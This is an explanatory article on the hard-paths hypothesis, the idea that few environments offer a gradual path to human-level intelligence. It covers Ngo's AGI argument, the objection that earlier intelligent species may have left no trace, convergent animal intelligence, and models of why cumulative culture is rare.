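# The hard-paths hypothesis: how rare is the evolution of human-level intelligence, and could earlier intelligent species have left no trace?

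## What does the hard-paths hypothesis say, and what is the objection to it?

The hard-paths hypothesis is the claim that few environments offer a gradual path by which natural selection can produce human-level general intelligence. If so, such intelligence evolved on Earth by rare luck, and most animal lineages, here or on other planets, would never evolve a mind that can do mathematics or discover scientific laws. The name comes from a debate about how soon engineers will build artificial intelligence (AI), but much of the evidence comes from biology and the fossil record.

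One reason to believe the hypothesis is that humans seem to be the only species ever to have evolved human-level intelligence. The objection is that the evidence shows only that a single species built a technological civilisation. An earlier species could have reasoned as well as humans do, made nothing that would last, and died out.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked which training environments would lead a learning system to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. A training environment is the set of tasks, the data or the simulated world from which the system gets its feedback. Under what Ngo called the "easy paths hypothesis", many environments give a learner a favourable route to general intelligence.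 Under his "hard paths hypothesis", it is rare for environments "to straightforwardly incentivise the development of general intelligence", and most learners get stuck with narrow skills.

The term seems to originate in Ngo's post, where he names the two views as he goes along ("let's call this the easy paths hypothesis"). When a commenter shortened the names to "easy paths" and "hard paths", Ngo asked them to restore the word "hypothesis" and blamed himself for "choosing bad terminology".

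Ngo pictures the problem as a landscape. Each point is one possible version of the learner, and the height of the ground there is the size of its errors, so training moves downhill. He asks how low the ground is where the general intelligences are and, separately, whether the slopes lead there. For evolution, it is easier to turn the landscape upside down, so that height stands for success in leaving offspring and a population climbs.

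In a bird species that hides seeds, a mutation that slightly improved memory for hiding places would mean fewer lost seeds and more chicks, so it would spread, as would later mutations like it. Once the birds found nearly all their seeds, extra brain tissue would use more food than it helped them find, and selection would stop favoring it. Birds that plan, talk and teach might raise many more chicks, and they may be not many mutations away. But if every route to those abilities begins with a change that leaves the birds with fewer chicks, selection will not take the population there. An easy-path environment is one where every step toward higher intelligence improves reproductive success.

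Language may be a real example of such a gap. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the ability to put rich meaning into sounds and the ability to recover it are each useless without the other.

The hypothesis could be true even if intelligence is obviously useful. According to a summary that Ngo endorsed in the same discussion, general intelligence could be the best thing to have in most environments and still be hard to reach, because what matters is whether any route towards it is steeper than the routes leading elsewhere. The difficulty also depends on the search method. A search that could jump anywhere on the map would not be hindered by hills and valleys, but Ngo assumed training methods that respond to the local slope, and natural selection works in much the same way.

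Ngo proposed a thought experiment for biology in which an animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or using more energy. Its body stays the same, humans stay away, and its brain evolves for a hundred million years or so. The more common easy-path environments are, the more species should reach general intelligence under these conditions. Ngo expected most to gain only some narrow new skills, because many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much and others could not handle complex tools even if they thought of them. This is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment, and he described himself as still very uncertain. He also agreed in the comments that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was some evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

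In September 2021, a team building a software model of the arguments about AI risk included the hypothesis as one of the model's linked claims. The team wrote that environments rarely "select for" general intelligence, a phrase that suits evolution better than Ngo's "incentivise". In the model, the hypothesis applies to two routes to human-level AI, evolving it in simulation and training it by deep learning, because each needs a suitable environment or dataset.

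According to the team, the hypothesis would be more likely if there is a hard step somewhere between the first neurons and humans, meaning a necessary evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable. It would also be more likely if general intelligence requires embodiment, meaning it can only develop in something that acts on a physical world or a good imitation of one. But the hypothesis could be true without either, for instance if a learner has to face its tasks in a carefully graded order.

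The team also distinguished two meanings of "rare luck". Earth may have had an unusual environment in which intelligence was likely to evolve, or an ordinary one in which evolution happened to produce something improbable. A perfect copy of Earth's environment would be likely to produce intelligence again in the first case, but would usually fail to in the second. Ngo's hypothesis, read strictly, is about the first.

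### The objection

A reader commenting on the 2021 model agreed that humans are clearly the first technology-using species on Earth, but argued that they may not be the first with human-level intelligence. A species with minds like ours but no opposable thumbs could have evolved millions of years ago and died out without leaving any artifacts that we would recognise.

In support, the reader listed unusual human traits other than intelligence. Humans live long, live together and have very long childhoods. Their hands are dexterous even for primates. They also live on land, while most animals live in water, where fires don't burn and an industrial revolution would be hard to start. If all of these traits helped to produce civilisation, intelligence alone may not be enough, and Earth's history might contain several species with human-level intelligence, only one of which built a civilisation.

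Much of this list also appears in Ngo's post, which names large groups, extended childhood, dexterous fingers, cooked meat, teaching, vocal ability and other traits that may have steered human ancestors *towards* general intelligence. The objector treats the overlapping traits as what an already intelligent species needs *in order to build*. If Ngo is right about hands, a species without them would probably not have become so intelligent in the first place, whereas the objector's view allows for a species that is just as intelligent without them. One of the model's makers replied along Ngo's lines that intelligence and dexterity tend to evolve together. Humans have both, so neither side can use the human example to settle the question.

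The objection is only that an earlier intelligent species could have existed, and it cites no fossil, site or date for one. It does show that having only one known civilisation is weaker evidence for a hard path to intelligence than it looks, because the difficulty could lie in getting from intelligence to civilisation. Ngo also argued from the human traits just listed and from AI systems that mastered chess or Go but could do nothing else, and the objection doesn't address those arguments.

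AI forecasters care about the hard-paths hypothesis because, if human-level minds evolve only in a rare environment, engineers could take a long time to find the right training tasks. If blind selection produces such minds in many environments, engineers have some reason to expect that many training environments will work too. The objection favours this more optimistic forecast, because if Earth had several human-level species in its past, repeating what evolution did would take less computing than the single known success suggests.

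### Minds, culture and machines

People in this dispute tend to conflate three things. Human-level cognition is the ability to reason, learn and plan as generally as a human does, whether or not the species makes anything. Cumulative culture is a stock of learned skills that each generation passes on and improves, until it holds more than any individual could invent. A technological civilisation has tools, fire and, eventually, industry.

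The rarity of intelligent species is easily confused with the rarity of species that are both intelligent and technological. Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition* summarizes the biologist Edward O. Wilson's *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), which argues that "highly intelligent, technologically complex species" are rare because certain traits have to be in place first. Candidates include bipedalism, large brains and opposable thumbs. Wilson may well be right about species that are both intelligent and technological, but his explanation does not establish how rare intelligent species are, with or without technology.

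| Human-level cognition | Cumulative culture | Technological civilisation | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Known: humans today |
| Yes | Yes | Not yet | Known: humans for most of their existence, with tools and fire but no industry |
| No sign of it | Traces | No | Known: some other animals |
| Yes | No | No | Conjecture: a solitary species that thinks well and teaches nothing |
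| Yes | Yes | No | Conjecture outside the human family: a sociable species that cannot make durable things |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, long before humans | Conjecture: the subject of the Silurian hypothesis |

The Silurian hypothesis, in the last row, is the idea that an industrial civilisation existed on Earth long before humans. Its proposers asked what evidence such a civilisation would leave. This is a much stronger claim than the objection requires. A search for ancient industrial pollution could provide evidence against the hypothesis, but it couldn't show whether there was an intelligent animal that never made fire.

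The second row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because human-level cognition has existed without an industrial civilisation. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and has had industry for less than 300 years. However, pre-industrial humans left stone tools and hearths, and the objection depends on a species that left neither.

The solitary thinker is the least secure entry. The objector suggested that an intelligent species whose members live mostly alone might never build a civilisation, noting that children who grow up outside human society often have severe and permanent mental disabilities. The same observation can also be evidence against such a species existing at all, because if human-like minds need contact with others to develop, intelligence may not persist without culture. But this evidence comes only from humans, and a solitary species would presumably have evolved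 to mature alone.

### Some biology and some dates

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. The standard example is the eye, which seems to have evolved many times. This suggests that eyes are useful in many environments and that the steps towards them are not hard. A trait known to have evolved only once has a singular origin, and people look for hard steps among such traits. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* recounts that the physicist Brandon Carter, who developed the hard-steps idea decades before Ngo wrote, proposed two candidates, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", by which he meant human-level abilities such as language.

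An evolutionary step that occurred only once was not necessarily improbable. In The Space Review, researchers who doubt the hard-steps view call for better evidence on how many times each candidate step occurred. For those that occurred once, they want to know whether the step was improbable in itself or whether environmental conditions explain why it happened only once. According to the objection from lost species, human-level cognition may likewise have evolved more times than we know of.

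To compare the brains of living and extinct animals, biologists often use the encephalization quotient (EQ). Large animals have large brains, mostly because they have large bodies, so the measure divides that effect out:

EQ = actual brain mass / expected brain mass for an animal of that body size

A common formula for mammals puts the expected brain mass at 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. For a 65-kilogram person, this is about 194 grams. A human brain weighs around 1,350 grams, so the EQ is about 7. A 200-kilogram bottlenose dolphin with a 1,600-gram brain has an EQ near 4. An elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a human's, but its EQ is not far above 1.

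EQ is useful for extinct species because researchers can estimate brain size from a skull and body weight from the rest of the skeleton. But it is a crude guide to intelligence, because it doesn't measure how densely neurons are packed or how they connect, and the expected brain mass depends on which animals were used to draw the curve.

The remaining concept is the observation selection effect, the bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved. Suppose that half of all habitable planets produce thinking beings in one universe, but only one in a billion does in another. If both universes are large enough, both contain thinkers, all of whom live on planets where intelligence evolved. The fact that it evolved on their own planet therefore doesn't tell them which universe they are in. Ngo uses this against the natural reply that intelligence must evolve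 easily because humans evolved it without anyone's help. Human existence proves that intelligence can evolve, but is poor evidence of how often it does. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount this evidence, but some discount is hard to avoid.

The effect also applies to evidence from other species. Elephants are long-lived, social and large-brained, and they can handle objects, yet they have not reached human-level intelligence. A participant in the discussion of Ngo's post conceded that this is not much evidence for hard paths, because if elephants had got there first, they would now be asking why primates had not. The argument needs reasons to think that elephants would never get there. Even then, elephants are not an independent sample, because their environment has much in common with that of human ancestors.

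The dates that matter most are these:

- About 539 million years ago the Cambrian period began. Most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record during it.
- 66 million years ago the end-Cretaceous extinction killed off the dinosaurs, apart from the birds.
- The Cenozoic era runs from that extinction to the present. Mammals spread into many of the places that the dinosaurs had left empty.
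- Somewhere around 6 or 7 million years ago, on common estimates, the ancestors of humans and of chimpanzees split into separate lineages.

The Cenozoic makes up about an eighth of the time since the Cambrian began, and the human line has been separate from the chimpanzee line for a little over one percent of it. Nearly all of animal history came before that split, so there was a long time in which an earlier intelligent species could have lived and left no trace.

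## Which parts of human intelligence have evolved many times, and which only once?

Other animals share most of the abilities that make up human intelligence. Tool making, learning from companions, solving unfamiliar problems and having a large brain for one's body size have each evolved several times, in lineages as far apart as crows and octopuses. Language and cumulative culture with no obvious ceiling each seem to have evolved only once. If some part of the evolutionary path from the first brains to human-level cognition is especially hard, it is probably near the human end.

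### The other clever animals

At least eight groups of living animals include species that combine a social life with tool use and good general problem-solving. The table gives each group's EQ, where biologists can calculate one, and a rough date for its abilities. The EQs for apes and monkeys include a correction for how closely the species are related, so they are not exactly comparable with the rest.

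| Group | Relative brain size | When the abilities probably evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | EQ of 3 to 4 in most species | Within the last 18 million years |
| Old World monkeys (Africa and Asia), such as baboons and macaques | Grew independently of the apes' | Within the last 18 million years |
| New World monkeys (the Americas), such as capuchins and spider monkeys | EQ of 3 to 4 in these two | Within the last 27 million years |
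| Toothed whales | EQ of 4 to 5 in dolphins | Brains grew about 35 million years ago, and again 15 to 20 million years ago in the dolphins' branch |
| Elephants | EQ a little above 1, from about 0.2 in early relatives | Steady growth from about 30 million years ago |
| Crows and their relatives | About level with apes | Within the last 15 million years or so |
| Parrots | About level with apes | 30 to 40 million years ago |
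| Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid | EQ does not apply | Mostly within the last 100 million years |

Some chimpanzee communities crack nuts with stone hammers, while others with the same nuts and stones do not, which suggests that young chimpanzees learn the skill from their elders. Macaque monkeys in Thailand also pound nuts with stones, and the flakes that break off by accident look almost exactly like some of the earliest cutting tools that archaeologists attribute to human ancestors. In South America, capuchin monkeys walk on two legs to carry hammer stones. The monkeys of the Old and New Worlds separated more than 36 million years ago, when their ancestors had brains about as large for their body size as that of a tarsier, a small solitary primate that uses no tools. Large brains therefore evolved separately in the two groups.

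Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, wear a sponge over the snout while they search the seabed, and daughters mostly learn this from their mothers. In 2025 Michael Weiss and colleagues reported that killer whales off the Pacific coast of North America bite off lengths of kelp and roll them between their bodies, apparently to groom each other. Wild elephants make few tools other than fly swats, which they break from branches. But in a Washington zoo, a young elephant named Kandula may have shown sudden insight when he rolled a plastic cube beneath hanging fruit and stood on it.

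Some of the best experiments have been done with birds. New Caledonian crows cut hooked probes from twigs in the wild, and in 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues tested whether they could also assemble a tool. The researchers put food in a box where only a long stick could reach it, then gave eight crows rods and hollow tubes that were each too short. Without being shown how, four of the crows fitted pieces together and got the food, and one went on to build tools from three and four pieces.

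In 2021 Mark O'Hara and colleagues reported that two of fifteen wild-caught Goffin's cockatoos in an Indonesian aviary made sets of wooden tools to get at the seeds of sea mangoes. The birds used a thick wedge to hold open a crack in the hard stone, then a sharp piece to pierce the seed's skin, and then a third tool to scoop the seed out. Biologists had previously seen such tool sets only in primates. The two birds probably worked out the technique for themselves, since the other thirteen didn't use it, so the behavior is good evidence that the cockatoos are intelligent but only weak evidence of culture.

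Octopuses and cuttlefish matter most for the question of convergence, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived around 600 million years ago and probably had no brain. One octopus species carries shells around and assembles them into a shelter when it needs one. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues offered cuttlefish a piece of prawn immediately or, if they left it alone, a live shrimp, which they prefer. The cuttlefish waited 50 to 130 seconds.

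The list depends partly on which animals people have studied. In January 2026 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg described a pet cow in Austria that scratches her back with the bristles of a broom and her softer underside with the handle end. One cow is not enough to add cattle as a ninth group, but few people had thought to check cattle for tool use.

Counting one origin per row gives eight origins of social, tool-using intelligence, nearly all within the last 100 million years. This is a minimum, because baboons and macaques probably became highly intelligent separately, as did capuchins and spider monkeys and, in part, octopuses and cuttlefish. However, the octopus row fits only a generous definition of "social". Many octopuses live alone, and squid, which live in groups all their lives, don't carry shells as some octopuses do. Removing that row would leave seven origins, all among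 vertebrates.

### Culture that builds on itself

Two studies published in 2024 make cumulative culture look less unique to humans than it once did. In Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a box that released peanuts only if the animal pulled out a drawer, held it open, put in a ball and closed it again. After three months none had solved it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned to use the box. Alice Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees. Untrained bees failed to solve a two-step puzzle in up to 24 days, but five of the fifteen bees paired with a trained demonstrator learned it.

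So chimpanzees and even bees can learn skills that they apparently can't invent. But humans devised the skills in both experiments, and neither experiment shows animals improving on what they learned.

New Caledonian crows may have improved their tools slightly by building on earlier designs. They tear tools from the edges of pandanus leaves, and each tool leaves its outline behind in the leaf. Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray examined more than 5,000 of these outlines and found three designs, whose distribution across the island suggests that crows developed the two more elaborate ones from a simpler ancestor. Nobody has watched this happen, and young crows raised by hand start using sticks without ever having seen it done, so some of the skill is inborn. Even if crows did develop the designs this way, they added only two to the original, far less than the human progression from stone flakes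 to radio telescopes.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, go further and question whether any single human ability is unique. They point out that wolves, dogs and monkeys follow another animal's gaze, that crows use tools, and that nearly every trait that seems necessary for technology exists to some degree in another species. This describes the individual traits fairly, but leaves open how hard it is for one species to evolve all of them in sufficient strength.

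### The case for rarity

The palaeontologist G. G. Simpson argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) that humans are a quirky product of one planet's history and that nobody should expect to find anything like them elsewhere. According to Lineweaver's summary in *Paleontological Tests* (2007), part of Simpson's case is that no species has ever evolved again after going extinct. That is true, but the hard-paths hypothesis is about an ability rather than a species, and a trait can evolve more than once, as sabre teeth did.

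The biologist Ernst Mayr made a better argument in 1995 against the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had written that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. Of the 28 or more phyla (the main divisions of the animal kingdom), only the one that includes vertebrates produced intelligence, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case. Within that phylum, only one small branch of the primates reached high intelligence. Sagan objected that bacteria had evolved smartness, since they were our ancestors. Lineweaver answers that Mayr meant the bacteria that stayed bacteria, which have not become smart in about three billion years.

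Mayr's count weakens Sagan's slogan, but it depends on what "high intelligence" means. He missed several cases if the term includes what crows and dolphins have, but if it means human-level cognition, the count is one, which nobody disputed. The count is also weak evidence about whether intelligence is useful, since a useful ability can still lack a gradual path to it.

Lineweaver, an astrobiologist, argues against what he calls the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", the idea that an intelligence niche exists and that other species would move into it if humans left. Its supporters had relied on a plot by Harry Jerison, who measured the skulls of living and fossil animals. The plot shows relative brain size rising over 200 million years and ends with humans. Lineweaver objects that anyone can produce such a trend by picking a species' most extreme feature and tracing it back in time. For example,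 the elephant's "nasalization quotient" (nose length divided by body length) also rises towards the present, but nobody takes this as evidence that evolution favours long noses.

This objection seems right about the human line, but it is harder to say what happened on the branches that split off from it. Lineweaver says that relative brain size stayed flat on most of them, including monkeys and apes, and rose only in birds, dolphins and a group of hoofed and meat-eating mammals. More recent work on fossil skulls doesn't fit this well. Monkeys in the Americas and in the Old World both started with a corrected EQ of around 1, and both now include species above 3. EQ rose in elephants as well. Still, the great majority of animal species never developed large brains, so the work on skulls supports the view that large brains evolved in several lineages but not in most.

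Lineweaver also argues that these cases were never independent. Humans and dolphins had the same ancestors until about 85 million years ago, and both inherited from them a head, a small brain and the genes that regulate its growth. He compares those genes to a limited set of toggle switches. If thousands of species flip the same few switches, some will get similar results by coincidence, and the similarity is no evidence about life that began elsewhere with different switches. He adds that heads evolved only once. On a family tree of all life with about 60 branches, only animals have them.

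The octopus is the obvious problem for this argument, at least where brains are concerned, since a common ancestor without a brain could hardly pass on a plan for a clever one. Lineweaver could appeal instead to the many genes that octopuses and vertebrates share. But the more important reply is that shared ancestry matters much less for life on Earth than for life elsewhere. If he is right and the switches explain everything, then any animal that inherited them, including every vertebrate that ever lived, had a reasonable chance of becoming intelligent. That would make it more plausible that an earlier species on this planet could have had human-level cognition.

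The definition of intelligence is also a problem. Lineweaver follows Sagan in defining human-like intelligence as the ability to build and operate a radio telescope, because that is what astronomers can search for. He notes that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years without building one, but concedes that an animal living underwater without hands might be unable to, or might not care to. That concession is close to the objection from lost species. He uses evidence about technological civilisation to draw a conclusion about intelligence. He calls the evidence "indirect and suggestive", and supports the search for alien signals partly because he may be wrong.

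### The case for convergence

Biologists have a broader version of this dispute, which Blount (2017), in *Replaying Evolution*, traces to a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould asked whether evolution, if rerun from the distant past, would produce the familiar living world again. He expected it would not, because he thought outcomes depend heavily on historical details.

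Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. He has collected cases in which unrelated lineages evolved the same solution, including the eye, sabre teeth in marsupial and placental hunters, and flight in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. If good solutions are few and selection keeps producing them, intelligence may be one of them. Conway Morris, whose 2003 book is subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, does not conclude that intelligent life is common in the galaxy, because he doubts that many planets are suitable for it.

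Lineweaver replies that the animals that evolved eyes had shared the basic chemistry of light detection for billions of years, and had been separate for only about an eighth of life's history. This weakens the case that eyes would evolve on other planets, but does little to weaken the claim that they evolve easily in animals on Earth.

The philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between the two in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He expects complex brains, social life and intelligence in a broad sense to evolve independently many times, but he thinks open-ended cumulative culture will be rare even on planets with clever social animals.

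The animal record fits Powell's split better than it fits either extreme. *The Cosmic Zoo* (Bains and Schulze-Makuch, 2016) distinguishes a "Many Paths" innovation, which different lineages reach by different mechanisms, from a "Random Walk" innovation, which needs an event or series of events so improbable that it is unlikely to happen twice. Crows, dolphins and octopuses solve comparable problems with very different brains, as Many Paths predicts. Open-ended culture has one known case, which fits a Random Walk, but we would also see a single case if the innovation were fairly easy and something had hidden or prevented the others.

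### What does "only once" prove?

There are at least four possible explanations for a trait that seems to have evolved only once. The trait may be improbable. It may have evolved several times, with every case but one now lost. The first lineage to evolve it may have blocked later ones by occupying the niche, or may have destroyed the conditions that made the trait possible. More than one of these explanations can be true, and they have quite different implications for the hard-paths hypothesis.

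**Real improbability.** On this explanation, seven other groups acquired the makings of open-ended culture and none went on to develop it, because the remaining distance is hard to cross. How strong is that evidence? Because of the observation selection effect, the calculation has to leave humans out. That leaves seven failures. If each group had a 35 percent chance of succeeding by now, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty:

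(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the record is compatible with each group having had anything from a practically zero chance to about a one-in-three chance of evolving human-level intelligence. The calculation assumes that the groups are independent and that none of them will evolve it later. Neither assumption is quite true, and a crow lineage might still evolve it in another ten million years.

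Nautilus' *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus* mentions that one-off species may be odd because their environment was unique. If open-ended culture was improbable, that supports the hard-paths hypothesis as Ngo meant it only if culture also needed a unique environment, rather than just a rare mutation.

**Lost cases.** Some innovations that seem unique may have evolved more than once. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij made the main argument for this in 2006. His paper *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* compared 23 innovations that biologists thought unique, including the genetic code, sex and feathers, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The unique ones were mostly much older, and Vermeij concluded that many of them probably had parallels that died out and left no recognisable fossils.

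To see how easily that could happen, he looked at more recent traits known to have evolved many times, such as the shell tooth that some sea snails use to hunt. According to Mills and colleagues, between 50 and 75 percent of the groups with a fossil record that had evolved such a trait contained five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily vanish. Mills and colleagues give a living example, an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Its ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium around 100 million years ago, independently repeating what the ancestors of plants had done over a billion years earlier. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

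One limit on this argument comes from Vermeij's own later work. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that he and Tracy Thomson counted 96 unique traits in the history of molluscs, of which 46 appeared in the first 96 million years and 50 over the next 444 million. Molluscs have shells and fossilise well, so missing fossils don't have to explain why all the old traits look unique, and some may really have evolved only once.

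The other limit matters more here because it concerns language. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, a news release on the 2006 paper, notes that most of the 23 unique innovations are more than half a billion years old, "with the exception of human language". Language evolved so recently that there has been little time for evidence of parallels to disappear. Vermeij expects that language would evolve again if history started over, but his argument from age does not support that expectation.

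Neanderthals partly confirm the lost-cases explanation for humans. They had brains as large as ours, made fire, ornaments and tools of several parts, and died out. But they are our close cousins, and much of their ability probably came from an ancestor they shared with us, so they count as at most a partial second origin. A lost case further back would be stronger evidence. It would also fit Vermeij's pattern of small groups, since the human genus has only one surviving species. The pattern shows that such a case could have disappeared, but we need fossil skulls to tell whether any extinct animal had the brain for it.

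**Blocking by the first arrival.** The first lineages to evolve a trait can keep others from evolving it later, which biologists call a priority effect. Bacteria, for example, evolved ways of living on light twice, using two different pigments. Burnetti and Ratcliff argue in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* that the two types divided the available niche so thoroughly that no newcomer could compete. Light-harvesting may therefore be easy to evolve, even though it has evolved only twice.

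Humans could also be keeping out rivals. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have begun several times among our close relatives, or among primates generally, with one lineage driving out the others. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. But a species can only block rivals once it exists, and ours is very young, while photosynthetic bacteria have had billions of years to do so. Our presence may explain why no other ape has developed a civilisation recently, but it can't explain why dolphins didn't in the previous 15 million years, or parrots in the previous 30 million.

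**Destroying the conditions.** The first lineage to evolve a trait can destroy the conditions others would need to evolve it, which Bains and Schulze-Makuch call "pulling up the ladder". Unlike blocking, this damage lasts even if the first lineage later disappears. The origin of life may be an example, because photosynthetic organisms filled the air with oxygen and so ended the chemistry in which life could start. Humans have done similar damage by wiping out other large animals and clearing the habitats of the remaining apes. If we died out tomorrow, the blocking would stop at once, but the species that might have followed us could already be gone. Like blocking, this bears on the present and the future but does not explain the long period before humans, when several lineages had large brains and tools.

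## Why might a clever species never develop technology?

Dolphins and parrots had large brains for many millions of years before humans built their first city. Perhaps neither group ever became clever enough to develop technology, but something else may have prevented it. Some obstacles, such as the amount of food a large brain needs, make human-level cognition harder to evolve, and so support the hard-paths hypothesis. Others, such as the lack of hands or fire, would stop even an animal that reasoned as well as humans do from developing technology. The objection from lost species depends on obstacles of this second kind.

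### The price of a large brain

An adult human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses around 20 percent of its resting energy. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that this share peaks at about two-thirds around age five, when the rest of the body grows slowly. A larger brain therefore spreads only if it brings in enough extra food, or keeps enough extra offspring alive, to make up for the energy it uses.

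The benefits also come late. In hunter-gatherer societies, young people typically eat more than they produce until their late teens, because hunting and finding food take years to learn. Such a long childhood benefits only a species that lives long. If 15 percent of a population died every year, only about 9 percent of the young would survive fifteen years of learning, compared with about 74 percent at a death rate of 2 percent.

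Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young anything. But elephants, killer whales and some parrots live for many decades, so a short life doesn't explain why they never developed technology.

### Land, hands and fire

Wilson thought that human ancestors made four "lucky turns" through an evolutionary maze, according to Scientific American: they lived on land, grew large bodies, had grasping hands, and came to eat meat and then control fire. Each change was useful in its own right at the time, but also affected what could evolve later, just as the descendants of pigs might one day live in the sea but will never fly.

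Land matters mainly because of fire. An underwater species could make simple stone tools, but it could not bake clay or smelt metals such as copper, which melts at almost 1,100 °C. Fire also needs enough oxygen in the air. Wilson concluded that no descendant of the dolphin or the octopus could photograph the moons of Saturn unless its ancestors had first moved onto land.

Body size matters because a small animal has no room for a large brain. Wilson's example is the leafcutter ant, which farms fungus in ventilated nests but has made no significant advance in 20 million years. However, parrot and songbird brains have roughly twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight, so nobody knows how large a body human-level cognition requires.

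Crows and cockatoos have no hands but make good tools with their beaks, and an elephant can handle unfamiliar objects with its trunk. But a beak is poorly suited to holding one thing still while hitting it with another. In his Scientific American article, the anthropologist Cadell Last agrees with Wilson that a technological species needs some grasping limb, though he thinks a fin or tentacle might do. He is less sure that such a species needs land and fire, since one known example is too small a sample to rule out other routes.

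Wilson's list combines requirements for a large brain with requirements for using it to build things. A dolphin already has a large body and eats meat. If dolphins had human-level minds, they would still have no hands and no fire, and would probably produce no more technology than they do now. This example is the clearest support for the objection, although hands may also have helped such minds to evolve.

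### Why culture is common but rarely accumulates

To develop technology, a land animal with hands still needs skills that no individual could invent alone. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) tries to explain why so few species have such skills. Many animals have culture in the sense that what they learn from others changes how they behave. One review listed 97 examples in foraging alone, from baboons to lizards and fish. Young rats, for instance, come to like a food after smelling it on another rat's fur. But an animal could have learned nearly all of these behaviors by itself. The exceptions Boyd and Richerson accept are human culture, birdsong and perhaps some chimpanzee behavior.

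Much animal culture depends on local enhancement, in which the activity of older animals draws younger ones to places where they learn the same behavior for themselves. A young monkey that follows its mother will find the same fruit trees and end up with her diet, even if it never watches her eat. In observational learning, by contrast, the young animal picks up a new behavior by watching another animal do it.

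Boyd and Richerson argue that only observational learning lets culture accumulate. Suppose an early human ancestor discovered how to strike sharp flakes from a stone. Companions who spent time around the same stones might discover it for themselves. But if they couldn't copy one another, a better technique would be lost when its inventor died, because every learner would start from nothing. Learners who could copy the better technique could build on it.

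Why, then, did observational learning not evolve everywhere? In Boyd and Richerson's models, the ability to copy has a cost, and at first there is almost nothing worth copying. While copiers are rare, the only skills around them are ones that individuals can discover alone. In the simpler model, an animal has a chance *δ* of discovering a useful skill by itself, the skill adds *D* to its fitness (roughly, its number of surviving offspring), and the environment changes with probability *γ* per generation, which makes the old skill useless. The ability to copy costs *K*. If each young animal observes one adult, and copying takes as much effort as discovery, then copying can spread from rarity only if

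δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D > K

Once copying is common, it will persist under a weaker condition:

δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D / [γ + (1 − γ)δ] > K

The ability to copy a skill can add far more fitness when it is common than when it is rare. Suppose that the skill is worth 100 units of fitness, an animal has a 5 percent chance of discovering it alone, and the environment changes once in a hundred generations. The ability to copy then adds about 5 units when it is rare and about 79 when it is common, because by then most adults have the skill. If having the ability also lowers fitness by 20 units, a species in which it was common would keep it, but a species without it would never acquire it by small, favorable steps. Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley". Ngo's hypothesis is about the same kind of gap, and this model shows how it can arise.

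Living in groups makes the valley shallower. If each young animal in this example could observe ten adults, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them had discovered the skill. Copying would then be worth about 38 units from the start, so a drawback of 20 units would no longer prevent it from spreading. A species could also cross the valley if the ability to copy evolved as a side effect. Boyd and Richerson suggest that our ancestors first evolved to understand others' beliefs and goals because this helped them predict what their companions would do, and that this understanding then let them copy those companions.

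In support, they cite capuchin monkeys, which are clever, sociable and good with tools, but seemed in laboratory tests not to learn by observation at all. This evidence dates from 1996. In 2024, chimpanzees and bumblebees learned to solve puzzle boxes from trained companions, which suggests that animals can learn more from each other than researchers believed in 1996. If so, something else must also stop their skills from accumulating.

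One possible reason, proposed by Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind in *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), is that most animals would need too much time to learn long sequences of actions. An animal that can do ten different things has 100 possible sequences of two actions but a million sequences of six, and trying them all would take longer than a lifetime. Most animals instead learn one action at a time, starting with the one that brings the reward and working backwards, while inborn tendencies narrow the search. This takes little time and works well for short tasks, but it fails when the early steps bring no reward and look pointless.

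Humans can remember and rearrange whole sequences. This takes a good memory for order, which other animals seem to lack. In 2017 the same three researchers collected 108 experiments on birds and mammals and found that the animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with the reverse, sometimes even after thousands of trials. According to Enquist and colleagues, the drawbacks of such a memory outweigh its benefits for an animal that must find every useful sequence by trial and error. The memory becomes worthwhile when the animal can learn working sequences from parents and companions. This creates another valley, because the memory is worth having only where there is culture, and rich culture depends on the memory.

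A few animals can manage a short sequence of steps, like the cockatoos that used three tools to open a sea mango. But fitting a stone point to a wooden shaft takes many more steps, most of which bring no reward by themselves.

### How much can one person work out alone?

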